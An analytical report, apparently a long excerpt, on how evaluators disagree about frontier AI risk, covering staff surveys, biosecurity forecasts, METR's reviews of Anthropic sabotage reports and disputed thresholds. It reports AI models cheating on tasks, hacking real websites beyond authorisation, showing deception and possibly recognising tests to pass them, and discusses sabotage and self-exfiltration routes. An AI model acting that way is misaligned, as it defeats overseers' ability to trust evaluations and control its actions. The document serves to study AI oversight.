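The top two rows compare a looser bar with a stricter one for the same people and the same model, much like regrouping the biopsy diagnoses. Disagreement is twice as high under the looser bar. This is unusually direct evidence on whether lowering the bar divides evaluators of a frontier model, but it depends on the three people who answered "likely". Each of them either revised or reinterpreted their answer later or never gave a direct one.

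Whether the count affects the flag depends on the decision rule. If a majority decides, Opus 4.6 doesn't get a flag in any row. If the developer rules a capability out only when everyone agrees the model lacks it, the model gets a flag in the first three rows. The decision would then depend on how Anthropic treated one person who didn't answer the question. This sensitivity to a single response is a drawback of a precautionary rule, and it gets worse as the panel grows, since a bigger group is more likely to include someone who misread the question.

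It's hard to say which row is closest to the truth. If the five misunderstood the question, the 46% measures that confusion, and the follow-up cleared it up with very little effort. If some of them gave way because a colleague had asked them to explain themselves, there was real disagreement that the zero doesn't reflect. Anthropic's explanation covers both people who had a different threshold in mind and people who changed their view, but doesn't give the number of each.

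A later survey is another reason not to read too much into small counts. Anthropic reported that 1 of 18 participants thought Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model than Opus 4.6, could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. On that count, 11% of pairs of participants would disagree, compared with 23% for the same question about Opus 4.6. The staff probably didn't think less of the stronger model, since one or two people can account for the difference in samples this small.

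### Whether people can judge how much AI helps them

METR's own research gave it another reason to distrust the survey. In 2025, it ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 real tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI tools. Before they started, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24% on average. Afterward, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. In fact, they had taken 19% longer on the tasks where they could use AI.

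The developers had the advantages a staff survey is supposed to offer, since they were skilled and were judging work they had just done. Their average estimate was still wrong about whether AI had helped or hurt. If a group can be this wrong in the same direction, agreement among its members is weak evidence that they're right.

The implications for Opus 4.6 are less clear. The developers in the trial overestimated AI, and if Anthropic's staff did the same, the model was even further from replacing a researcher than they thought, which would support Anthropic's conclusion. But the staff also had to estimate what somebody could get out of the model after three months of work on its scaffolding, and METR was especially doubtful that people could do this for a model they hadn't used much. They could easily have guessed too low, since the experimental scaffold more than doubled the model's best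 result on the code-speeding task.

The slowdown is out of date because the trial used tools from early 2025. The gap between what people believed and what METR measured still matters for surveys, though newer tools might have narrowed or widened it.

### Expert forecasts of biological risk

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists about the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran with novices. Before the results came out, the 77 participants predicted how many novices would complete all three core tasks.

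| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts were in between. The groups were small and the differences between them are noisy, but the people who knew most about the laboratory work made the worst predictions, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it is for a beginner. If a developer raised a flag whenever its experts expected at least 30% of novices to succeed with AI, the median virologist's prediction would have triggered a flag, but the median superforecaster's would not. The developer's choice of panel could therefore have determined whether it raised a flag before anyone looked at a model.

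Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters for the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was 0.3%. A quarter of the forecasters said 0.005% or less, and a quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the forecasts covered a 200-fold range.

If these forecasters voted on whether to raise a flag with the bar at a 1% risk, about a quarter would flag and 38% of pairs would disagree. Lowering the bar to 0.3% would raise disagreement to about 50%, and lowering it further to 0.005% would bring disagreement back down to 38%. The theory predicts this rise and fall, but more than a third of pairs would disagree wherever in that 200-fold range a developer set the bar.

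Forecasters who predicted the trial well didn't agree much more than the others. Among the 15 most accurate, the middle half of estimates still ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%. A forecaster can correctly predict what novices will manage in a laboratory without knowing much about how often somebody will try to start an epidemic.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and Parry and colleagues report that the range of forecasts became notably narrower. They attribute this to the forecasters seeing both the trial results and each other's predictions. The narrowing is therefore hard to interpret, because some forecasters may simply have moved toward the group average.

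Experts in an earlier survey made the opposite mistake about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments. Most participants didn't expect AI to do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025.

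So experts underestimated how soon AI would score well on a written test, but overestimated how much it would help novices in a real laboratory. A developer can't correct for this by shifting every expert's estimate in the same direction, because experts who judged a model's danger by its test scores would need the opposite correction from those who judged it by what novices could do with it.

In the same survey, the experts considered a future in which AI lets half of non-experts make a living influenza virus. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 1.25%, or 0.4% if AI companies protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. If an assessor doesn't specify whether these safeguards are in place, two people who agree about a model could give risk estimates that differ threefold because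 only one of them assumes the safeguards.

### Early triggers and vague ones

People seem to disagree more about distant or loosely defined dangers than about specific results. After learning the 2025 trial's results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters predicted the results of repeating it with newer models. For a repeat in 2026, the median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would succeed, and the middle half of forecasts ranged from 6% to 7.5%. For 2030, the median was 11%, and the middle half ranged from 8% to 15%.

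If a developer asked evaluators to raise a flag whenever they expected at least 10% of novices to succeed, fewer than a quarter of these forecasters would flag the 2026 models, and fewer than 38% of pairs of forecasters would disagree. Between half and three quarters would flag the 2030 models, and between 38% and 50% of pairs would disagree. The event and the bar are the same in both years, but the later forecasts are more spread out and closer to the 10% bar, and both changes add to the disagreement.

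The contrast with the outbreak forecasts is much larger, but the comparison isn't fair. The 200-fold range comes from the first survey, before the forecasters had seen any results, while the predictions about new trials come from people who already knew that 5.2% had succeeded last time. Ratios also make small probabilities look far apart. The middle half of the outbreak forecasts covers only about one percentage point, less than the 1.5 points for the 2026 trial. But any bar a cautious developer might choose for outbreaks would probably fall inside that range, so the forecasters would still disagree about whether to flag the risk.

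A 2022 forecasting tournament shows a hint of the same pattern. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters generally expected less catastrophic biological risk than experts did. The two groups were closest on natural pathogens, where the medians were 1% and 0.85%. Both groups could consult a long history of natural epidemics, but there is no such history for engineered ones. Because these figures are medians, they don't show how much people within each group disagreed.

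In the Opus 4.6 survey, the effect of an early trigger is hard to separate from the effect of a vague one. Respondents judged whether the model could do the job within three months, a lower bar than whether it could do so already, but they also had to decide how much improvement counted as "modest". Anthropic's account of the follow-up suggests that at least some of the disagreement came from people having different thresholds in mind. An early trigger can still be precise. Two evaluators who watched the same trial would have little to argue about if the trigger were "one novice in ten completes the core tasks", which is a fairly low level of danger. "Fully automate the work of a researcher" describes a much higher level, yet 16 people at the same company seem to have understood it in several ways.

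## What outside reviews of developers' conclusions show

METR's review of the staff survey is one of a few cases where an outsider examined a developer's whole argument about risk instead of only testing the model. These reviews are the closest thing to a published second opinion, since two evaluators judge the same model, often from much of the same evidence, and readers can see both conclusions. So far, the outside reviewers have nearly always accepted the developer's risk rating but found fault with the argument for it.

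### How METR grades a claim

METR splits a developer's report into its main claims and assesses each one in three ways:

- Adequacy of information: did the developer explain its evidence clearly, or leave gaps that it could easily have filled by sharing more?
- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is the developer no more confident than the evidence allows?
- Agreement: does METR itself think the claim has strong support, either from the report or from other sources?

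METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) uses three grades for information and rigour. "Sufficient" means METR found minor problems at most, "non-critical" means it found a significant problem that doesn't change the report's main conclusion, and "critical" means it found a problem bad enough to make it reject that conclusion. METR has so far graded agreement as "agree", "mostly agree" or "uncertain".

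Separate grades help because a reviewer can agree with a conclusion for reasons the developer never gave. For example, two reviewers might endorse a report that rates a model's risk as very low. One finds the report's argument convincing. The other thinks the argument fails, but has tested the model and found it too weak to be dangerous. A single verdict would hide their disagreement about the argument. They may well disagree about the next model's rating if the developer repeats the argument and that model is no longer too weak to be dangerous.

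But because "critical" implies rejecting the main conclusion, a report whose conclusion METR accepts can't get that grade, however poor its reasoning.

### The pilot review of Claude Opus 4

In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and the similar Opus 4.1. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model holding back its effort on safety research or copying itself out of the company's control, and rated the overall risk as very low but not negligible. Anthropic's policy didn't require the report, since Opus 4 hadn't crossed the relevant threshold. The company described the exercise as a trial of a possible accountability process (Anthropic, 2025) and asked METR and its own Alignment Stress-Testing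 team for reviews.

METR graded 16 claims. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two, that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that the model was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. METR's main worry was that the model could be doing a lot of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations wouldn't make obvious, but it considered this unlikely given its experience with earlier models and this model's limited abilities. It judged the evidence for the most important parts of the report strong enough to support the conclusion.

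Anthropic revised the report before METR finalized its review. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 and 9. Anthropic also found a factual mistake because of a question from METR. It had told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible and rewrote parts of the report. Written reasoning is weaker evidence about a model if training gave the model an incentive to make it look good.

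Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, say that an internal review team and METR both endorsed the risk rating but doubted some of the arguments. Bowman and colleagues largely agreed with the reviewers and thought that more time and discussion could have settled some of the differences. The three judgments of the risk weren't independent, however, because METR saw a draft of the internal team's review early in its own work.

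### The review of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and again rated the risk as very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again agreed, but METR's grades were noticeably worse than before, a change that the verdicts alone don't show.

| | Opus 4, October 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Opus 4.6, after Anthropic's March revision |
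|---|---|---|---|
| Claims graded | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Agree | 14 | 9 | 10 |
| Mostly agree | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Uncertain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claims with a significant problem of rigour | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Claims with a significant problem of information | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The October grades are for a report that Anthropic had already revised, so the fairest comparison is between the first and last columns. The individual issues show a similar change. After revision, METR's list had three significant issues for Opus 4 and six for Opus 4.6, with nine minor issues for each.

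The bottom two rows show that in 2026 METR had no significant complaint about missing information but found problems with the reasoning behind about half the claims. METR and Anthropic had much the same evidence but disagreed about how much it proved, so sharing more documents would have done little to resolve the disagreement.

METR mainly questioned the sensitivity of Anthropic's alignment assessment, meaning how likely it was to detect a problem if there was one. Models can sometimes tell that a scenario is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may behave differently as a result. METR also knew of some fairly mild misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, so it suspected there was more. For example, in its own tests of how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for Opus 4.5, although the setup and checks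 differed between the two models.

A pass is weaker evidence against misalignment when the test is less sensitive. Suppose a well-behaved model always passes a test, and a misaligned model that doesn't recognise the test passes 10% of the time. A pass then cuts the odds that the model is misaligned by a factor of 10. If a misaligned model instead recognises the test half the time and behaves well whenever it does, it passes 55% of the time, and a pass cuts the odds by a factor of only about 1.8. Two evaluators who disagree about how often models recognise tests will therefore learn very different amounts from the same pass.

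METR's other major objection was that Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do unaided. The main evidence was the survey of 16 employees, and METR didn't think such a survey would reliably catch worrying new abilities. Anthropic considered most of its existing tests saturated, but METR thought tests that could set an upper limit were still feasible, so they disagreed about whether Anthropic needed to rely on soft evidence at all.

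After Anthropic revised the report in March, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones from its review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had focused on a single stage of training as the likely source of misalignment, when other stages might also produce it. With that issue resolved, METR moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that Anthropic's current training practices are unlikely to produce a model with dangerous goals. METR kept both major objections and remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment.

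Anthropic's private answers to METR resolved some smaller disputes but didn't always make METR more confident. In one experiment, Opus 4.6 had done worryingly well at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR that the experiment had methodological flaws and that the model's true performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability, but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed flaws.

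### Reviews from public evidence

Other outsiders have reviewed developers' conclusions without an invitation or access to private material. In September 2026, MCNAIR examined Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, the threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons. It agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold, but thought the decision depended far too much on the subjective judgement of a few people.

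MCNAIR estimated that fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and that only three gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons. By the method METR used for the staff survey, a unanimous panel of three is compatible with up to about 63% of similar experts holding the opposite view, compared with about 17% for a panel of 16. A different three experts could easily have been split.

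The score from one automated design task may have understated the model's ability. The instructions gave people two to three hours, while the model had a budget of a million tokens (the chunks of text that models process), worth about $50. MCNAIR estimated that this gave people two to ten times the model's resources. It was also concerned that Anthropic hadn't reported any outside assessment of chemical and biological risk, even though outsiders had reviewed a version of the model for other dangers.

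MCNAIR's example of the kind of review it wanted was a report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that also tested ChatGPT agent. In such a review, the assessor sees all the private data behind the developer's decision, gets answers to follow-up questions and publishes its own conclusion about the risk. This is particularly useful for soft evidence, because outsiders can't check an unpublished interview with an expert the way they can look at sample questions from an automated test.

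When Epoch AI examined three developers' biological tests, it found that it could clearly interpret only the results of automatically graded question sets, because the developers had published too little about the other tests. These question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A reviewer without access to the softer evidence may disagree with a developer about it only because they haven't seen it.

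In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the report Anthropic published in August. Anthropic's claims pointed to a very low risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, but it rated the risk "low" because it was uncertain. Mowshowitz strongly agreed with that rating but rejected some of the claims behind it, including the claim that Anthropic's list of eight routes to disaster was enough to cover the danger. He argued that a developer can't show it is safe by dealing with the threats it has already thought of, because the next problem may not be on the list.

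In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that some safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying too much on the idea that making weapons requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't easily get from written instructions. They believe developers underestimate what an attacker could do with written help, so better documentation of the existing tests wouldn't satisfy them.

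### Whether softer evidence brings more disagreement

The table lists the cases roughly from least to most dependent on people's impressions. The order is a judgement call, particularly in the middle.

| Case | Softness of the evidence | Does the outsider accept the conclusion? | Does the evidence support it, in the outsider's view? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI on the precautionary safeguards for Opus 4 | Fairly low: many scored tests, some expert opinion | Largely | The tests gave no strong evidence of danger, but enough for precaution |
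| METR on sabotage by Opus 4 | Medium: tests, audits and observed behaviour | Yes | Yes, with some weak arguments |
| Mowshowitz on misalignment in the August 2026 report | Medium: tests, with several claims based on experience | Yes | Only in part |
| METR on sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Fairly high: tests, but mainly a staff survey on the limits of its abilities | Yes | Only in part |
| MCNAIR on Mythos 5.1 and new weapons | High: a small number of experts | Yes | Yes for now, but too dependent on those experts |
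| METR on automated research by Opus 4.6 | Very high: mainly a survey of 16 staff | Yes | No |

No evaluator in the table rejected the developer's conclusion, so softness made no visible difference to whether they agreed about the danger, though it seems to have affected whether they agreed that the evidence was sufficient. METR's three reviews show decreasing confidence in the reports' own evidence. For Opus 4, METR found that evidence strong enough. For sabotage by Opus 4.6, it said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. For automated research by the same model, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone.

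Opus 4.6 was also more capable than Opus 4, which makes any argument for low risk harder to make, whatever the evidence. Comparing the two reviews of Opus 4.6 avoids that problem, because the model and the reviewer are the same. METR was harsher on the argument that relied more on the staff survey. But the two arguments were about different dangers, and one comparison can't show that the survey was why METR was harsher.

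MCNAIR also breaks the pattern, because it accepted a decision that depended on very few experts. METR's biggest objection to the Opus 4.6 sabotage report was about tests, which are supposed to be the firmer kind of evidence. METR and Anthropic disagreed about what a good result on those tests meant. This fits the finding by Acemoglu and colleagues that people can fail to agree when they are unsure how to interpret a signal. Staff surveys are often hard to interpret, and so is a perfect score from a model that may know it is being tested.

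METR's grades are stronger evidence that the disagreement was about proof. Across the October and February reviews, METR fully agreed with all 20 claims for which it found the reasoning sufficient, but with only 3 of the 11 for which it found a significant problem. It never wrote "disagree". These numbers somewhat exaggerate the connection between reasoning and agreement, because the same people assigned both grades and METR's definition of agreement already includes how well the evidence supports a claim.

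### How the bar would change the result

Most of these reviews examined decisions not to raise a flag. Under a strict bar, METR and Anthropic would have agreed in all three of METR's reviews, because neither thought anyone had shown that the model was dangerous.

Under a lower bar, evaluators would raise a flag unless the developer's own evidence ruled out the danger. Anthropic thought its evidence was good enough in all three cases. METR would probably have voted for a flag on automated research, and might have done so on sabotage by Opus 4.6. The two would therefore probably have split on at least one of the three flags, even though neither's opinion about the danger would have changed. A lower bar can thus expose disagreement about whether the evidence is good enough that would not show up in votes under a strict bar.

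The effect depends on what evidence the rule allows. If it allowed the test results and the record of public use that persuaded METR about automated research, the split would disappear. But a model has no record of public use before its release, when a flag would be most useful.

A loose bar also makes outside reviewers less likely to dispute the flags a developer does raise. Epoch AI could criticise the tests of Opus 4 and still largely endorse the extra safeguards, because under a precautionary rule weak evidence can be a reason for a flag. This matches the earlier worked example, in which lowering the bar made evaluators less likely to dispute a colleague's flag and more likely to dispute a colleague's decision not to raise one. The reviews offer some support for that pattern but prove little, because they cover only one flag and a handful of decisions not to flag.

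### The terms of the reviews

There are few outside reviews, and nearly all of them concern Anthropic. METR wrote half of the reviews in the table. Outsiders have tested other companies' models, but testing a model isn't the same as reviewing its developer's argument about risk. SecureBio (2026), for example, spent a week in April testing OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the model beat every human expert's score on questions about biology. That is useful evidence about the model, but it doesn't show whether an outsider would accept OpenAI's reasoning about the risk.

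Anthropic also chose METR to review its sabotage reports. A developer can pick a reviewer who is likely to be sympathetic, and a reviewer who wants to be invited back has a reason to be gentle. METR's harsh review of the staff survey suggests that this pressure wasn't overwhelming. Still, invited reviews probably understate how much two randomly chosen evaluators would disagree. Brent and McKelvey, who dispute the danger itself, weren't reviewing a report at a developer's request.

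METR had far more access than an ordinary reader. For the Opus 4 review, it read the unredacted report, sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm and asked to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers. It interviewed only one before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. For Opus 4.6, it asked about more than two dozen points and sent Anthropic a draft of its review after two weeks. This access makes a review better informed, but the reviewer depends on the developer for much of the evidence.

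Anthropic also had some control over publication. Under a nondisclosure agreement, it checked both sabotage reviews for confidential information before they came out. It made no changes to the 2025 review. In 2026, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model, and said that none of its major conclusions depended on the missing details. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic could also have vetoed the 2026 review, but it didn't. METR was free to say publicly that a review was under way, so outsiders might have noticed if one had failed to appear. METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

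SecureBio sets stricter terms for its own assessments. It sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, but never accepts funding that depends on the results. Developers can see a report in advance and point out confidential business information, but they can't remove unfavourable findings. SecureBio also states whether any redactions affect its conclusions.

The most basic limit, which better terms wouldn't remove, is that these models may have been far from the bar. METR's confidence about Opus 4 came partly from the model's limited abilities, and evaluators rarely disagree about a model that is clearly too weak to be dangerous. Their agreement about the danger of Opus 4 is therefore weak evidence of how they would judge a model close to the bar.

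## What recorded disputes show

Public arguments over particular decisions are better evidence of disagreement about hard cases than invited reviews are, but they are a biased sample because people rarely report meetings where everyone agreed. One way to test whether a lower bar caused a dispute is to ask what the same people would have done under a stricter one. If they would have argued just as much, the lower bar made no difference. If they would have voted alike while still holding different opinions, the lower bar revealed an existing disagreement. If they would have had nothing to argue about, the lower bar caused the dispute.

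### The August 2026 misalignment rating

On 14 August 2026, in its second Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the company attributed the increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, but also wrote that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'".

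Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the incidents. On 30 July, the company reported three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment let them reach the internet. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which it was deliberately given internet access. In both cases, the models were intentionally run without their cyber safeguards. The Risk Report covers the period up to 15 July, so Anthropic changed the rating because of later disclosures, and did so before it had read the transcripts from the institute's test.

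Anthropic argues for "very low" by assessing different sources of danger separately. It expects little catastrophic harm from known misbehaviour. It thinks severe misalignment across many situations would probably have shown up by now, but it is less sure about misalignment that appears only in particular circumstances. Much of this depends on the claim that the models aren't good at evading oversight without leaving traces, since the absence of warning signs would otherwise prove little.

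A developer can accept such an argument and still choose a higher rating if it isn't sure the argument is sound. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 if the argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. With a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, the overall risk is about 2 in 10,000. With a 5% chance it is about 6 in 10,000, and with a 20% chance about 21 in 10,000. Two executives who can't find a fault in the argument could therefore reach risk estimates that differ tenfold, because one of them thinks an undiscovered fault is more likely.

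Anthropic had a Claude model review the draft and then published the review, which is how outsiders know that people inside the company disagreed. The model, an instance of Mythos 5, had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and produced the review in 24 minutes. According to the review, the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people arguing both ways.

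This is decent evidence that the argument happened, because the model had access to staff messages, and Anthropic published the sentence and called the review's criticisms fair. It is poor evidence of how large the split was, since "contested" could describe two dissenters or half the leadership. The review also has a conflict of interest, which it acknowledges at the start, because a Claude model was assessing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models.

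Judging from Anthropic's published reasoning, those in favour of raising the rating could have argued that the incidents were a surprise, that the company hadn't finished investigating them, and that a safety argument should lose some credibility when its authors are surprised. Those against could have replied that the models were taking hacking tests with their safeguards off, that Anthropic had seen no sign of a hidden goal beyond doing well at the task, and that a rating loses its meaning if it can rise while the argument behind it stays the same.

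Outside readers disagreed about how far the rating should have moved. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's reading, calls the change a precautionary bump that Anthropic didn't think its formal reasoning required. Mowshowitz thought "very low" would be misleading at best and was inclined to call the risk "medium". Anthropic had separately rated the risk that somebody deliberately makes a model misaligned as "low", and he argued that the total includes that risk, so it can't be "very low". His argument is right if the labels mean the same thing in both ratings.

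Mowshowitz also suggested that the incidents were direct evidence against one step of Anthropic's argument, not only a reason for uncertainty. That step is the claim that Anthropic would probably notice a model that was trying to do harm. In one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, but Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. An evaluator who sees the incidents this way would raise the rating under almost any bar.

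Some of the disagreement may be about words, since, as Mowshowitz notes, the labels don't have strict definitions. For example, the summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 originally called the alignment risk "low". On 25 June the company corrected this to "very low" to match the body of the document, but seven weeks later the Risk Report called the risk "low" again.

If Anthropic had set a fixed rule, either that the rating must follow the argument or that it must go up one level after a surprising incident, people who agreed about the argument would have had little to dispute. The senior staff may have been arguing about which of these rules to apply, which is the problem of evaluators using different bars. In that case, a lower bar would have caused the dispute only because nobody had settled on it beforehand.

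According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, Anthropic rated the risk from automated AI research "low" and separately said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. Two people who would have chosen different single labels can still both accept the rating together with the stated doubt.

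### The corrected rating for February

Anthropic also raised a risk rating retroactively. In February 2026 it rated the risk from its models' help with known biological weapons as "very low", but in August it said the risk in February had been "low". Nobody seems to have reported a dispute over the change.

The company had found that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block help with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many of the vendors couldn't have screened out the kind of person the filters are meant to stop. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging, so no alarms were recorded for traffic that should have raised them.

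The Next Web reports that Anthropic then used another Claude model to search the old transcripts, and it marked 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from red-teaming. Staff read the 62, along with 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the real-world risk. It was more worried about an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

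Both rating changes were partly about unknown problems, and both went from "very low" to "low". Unlike the other change, the biological correction started from a fact that nobody could reinterpret, since the filters had either run or not. This fits the earlier prediction that people converge on evidence whose meaning they all accept. The bar was irrelevant because the February rating had left out a route to harm, which would have been wrong under any standard of proof.

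The February report didn't address the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so a survey of the staff who worked on it might have found almost no disagreement about the biological rating.

### Rewritten thresholds

CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for help with new chemical and biological weapons, used to cover a model that could "significantly help" threat actors. Since 26 May 2026 it has covered a model that can "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this means that a well-resourced team could use the model to carry out the whole process, from design to dissemination, without recruiting the world-leading specialist, one of a few hundred, it would otherwise need. Such a team might have millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top programmes. The comparison is with a world that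 has only the AI models of 2023, and the weapons are ones that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19.

Anthropic's stated reason for the revision was that it would "better track the threat model of concern". In August, Anthropic reported that its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift (extra ability) but don't meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, reporting that they may give such uplift would have come close to admitting that they had crossed the threshold.

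A reasonable defence of the change is that "significantly help" is vague enough to describe any good research tool, while the new version specifies the team, the task and the year to compare against.

Mowshowitz accepted that substituting for experts is a sensible main scenario, but objected to looking only at that path. He also complained more broadly that companies change rules when a model is about to break them. He expects a developer to rewrite or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to treat it as crossed if a model is obviously dangerous in the way the rule was meant to catch. He thinks companies should be able to loosen thresholds, since a rule that can never become more lenient has to start out lax, but he wants them to accept some real sacrifice before they change one.

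The new wording also leaves some cases unclear. Suppose a team can do every step except one, and a model supplies the missing knowledge. One evaluator might say that the model has replaced the specialist the team would have had to recruit. Another might say that the model can't do most of the work and so replaces nobody. They would disagree about the flag even though they agree about the model and the team.

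Here Anthropic raised the capability level required for a flag, and a dispute still followed. Precaution may have contributed indirectly. A developer that flags whatever it can't rule out will eventually flag a model it considers acceptable, which gives it a reason to raise the threshold. It also has a commercial reason to do so, because a crossed threshold brings bad publicity and calls for stronger safeguards. However, Anthropic applied extra protections in response to CB-2 anyway, so the rewording probably did more to limit embarrassment than to save money.

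The threshold for automated AI research has caused a similar but less hostile dispute. In April 2026, after readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic clarified that the threshold refers to doubling the pace of AI progress, not doubling researchers' productivity. In its example, if the effective resources going into AI normally grow ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means they grow 81-fold, because two years of progress happen in one. Doubling researchers' output wouldn't necessarily double the pace.

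In July Anthropic also had to decide whether the threshold would be met if AI tools sped up research dramatically but other sources of progress dried up, leaving the overall pace unchanged. One evaluator could say that AI had caused a dramatic acceleration, while another could say that nothing had accelerated. Anthropic decided that this wouldn't count, and acknowledged that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Before each clarification, two people could have voted differently while agreeing on every fact, whatever standard of proof they used.

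A 2024 dispute involved the same kind of ambiguity. Anthropic's first policy defined early signs of autonomous replication as a 50% success rate on certain tasks. When the company tested Claude 3 Opus, it called a 50% score on five such tasks a "yellow line", a warning level past which it could no longer rule out the real danger. A critic accused the company of downgrading a threshold to a warning. Other readers checked the policy, which listed the five tasks only as examples and placeholders, and the critic withdrew the accusation.

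Anthropic later conceded that it had changed its test tasks and that the policy's ambiguous wording could have required it to update the policy too. The early-warning line made the confusion possible because one number could now refer to either level, but the dispute was not about how dangerous Claude 3 Opus was.

### A precautionary flag and its obligations

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, is the clearest case of a lower bar causing a dispute. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour for such a model and that the company had released this one without them. The group argued that this broke California's law.

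OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that had High hacking ability and could also act on its own over long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, but accepted that its framework was ambiguous on the point.

If OpenAI had waited for proof, it wouldn't have raised the flag, and nobody could have accused it of neglecting the obligations that come with one. The two sides disagreed about what a High rating requires, and then about long-range autonomy, a different ability that is also hard to measure. They did not dispute the rating itself. This supports the idea that lowering the bar changes what evaluators disagree about.

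Neither party was neutral, since a watchdog group looks for broken promises and OpenAI had its reputation and possible fines at stake. The dispute also shows why developers might avoid raising a precautionary flag if it brings every obligation of a proven one. But outsiders learn very little from a flag if developers can choose which obligations come with it.

Anthropic avoided this argument with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out the same month. It had already promised to write a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold for automated research. Critics therefore had no missing report to complain about, though they could still dispute the evidence, as METR did.

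### A shelved model and a divided staff

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. An earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level for hacking. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly showed more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

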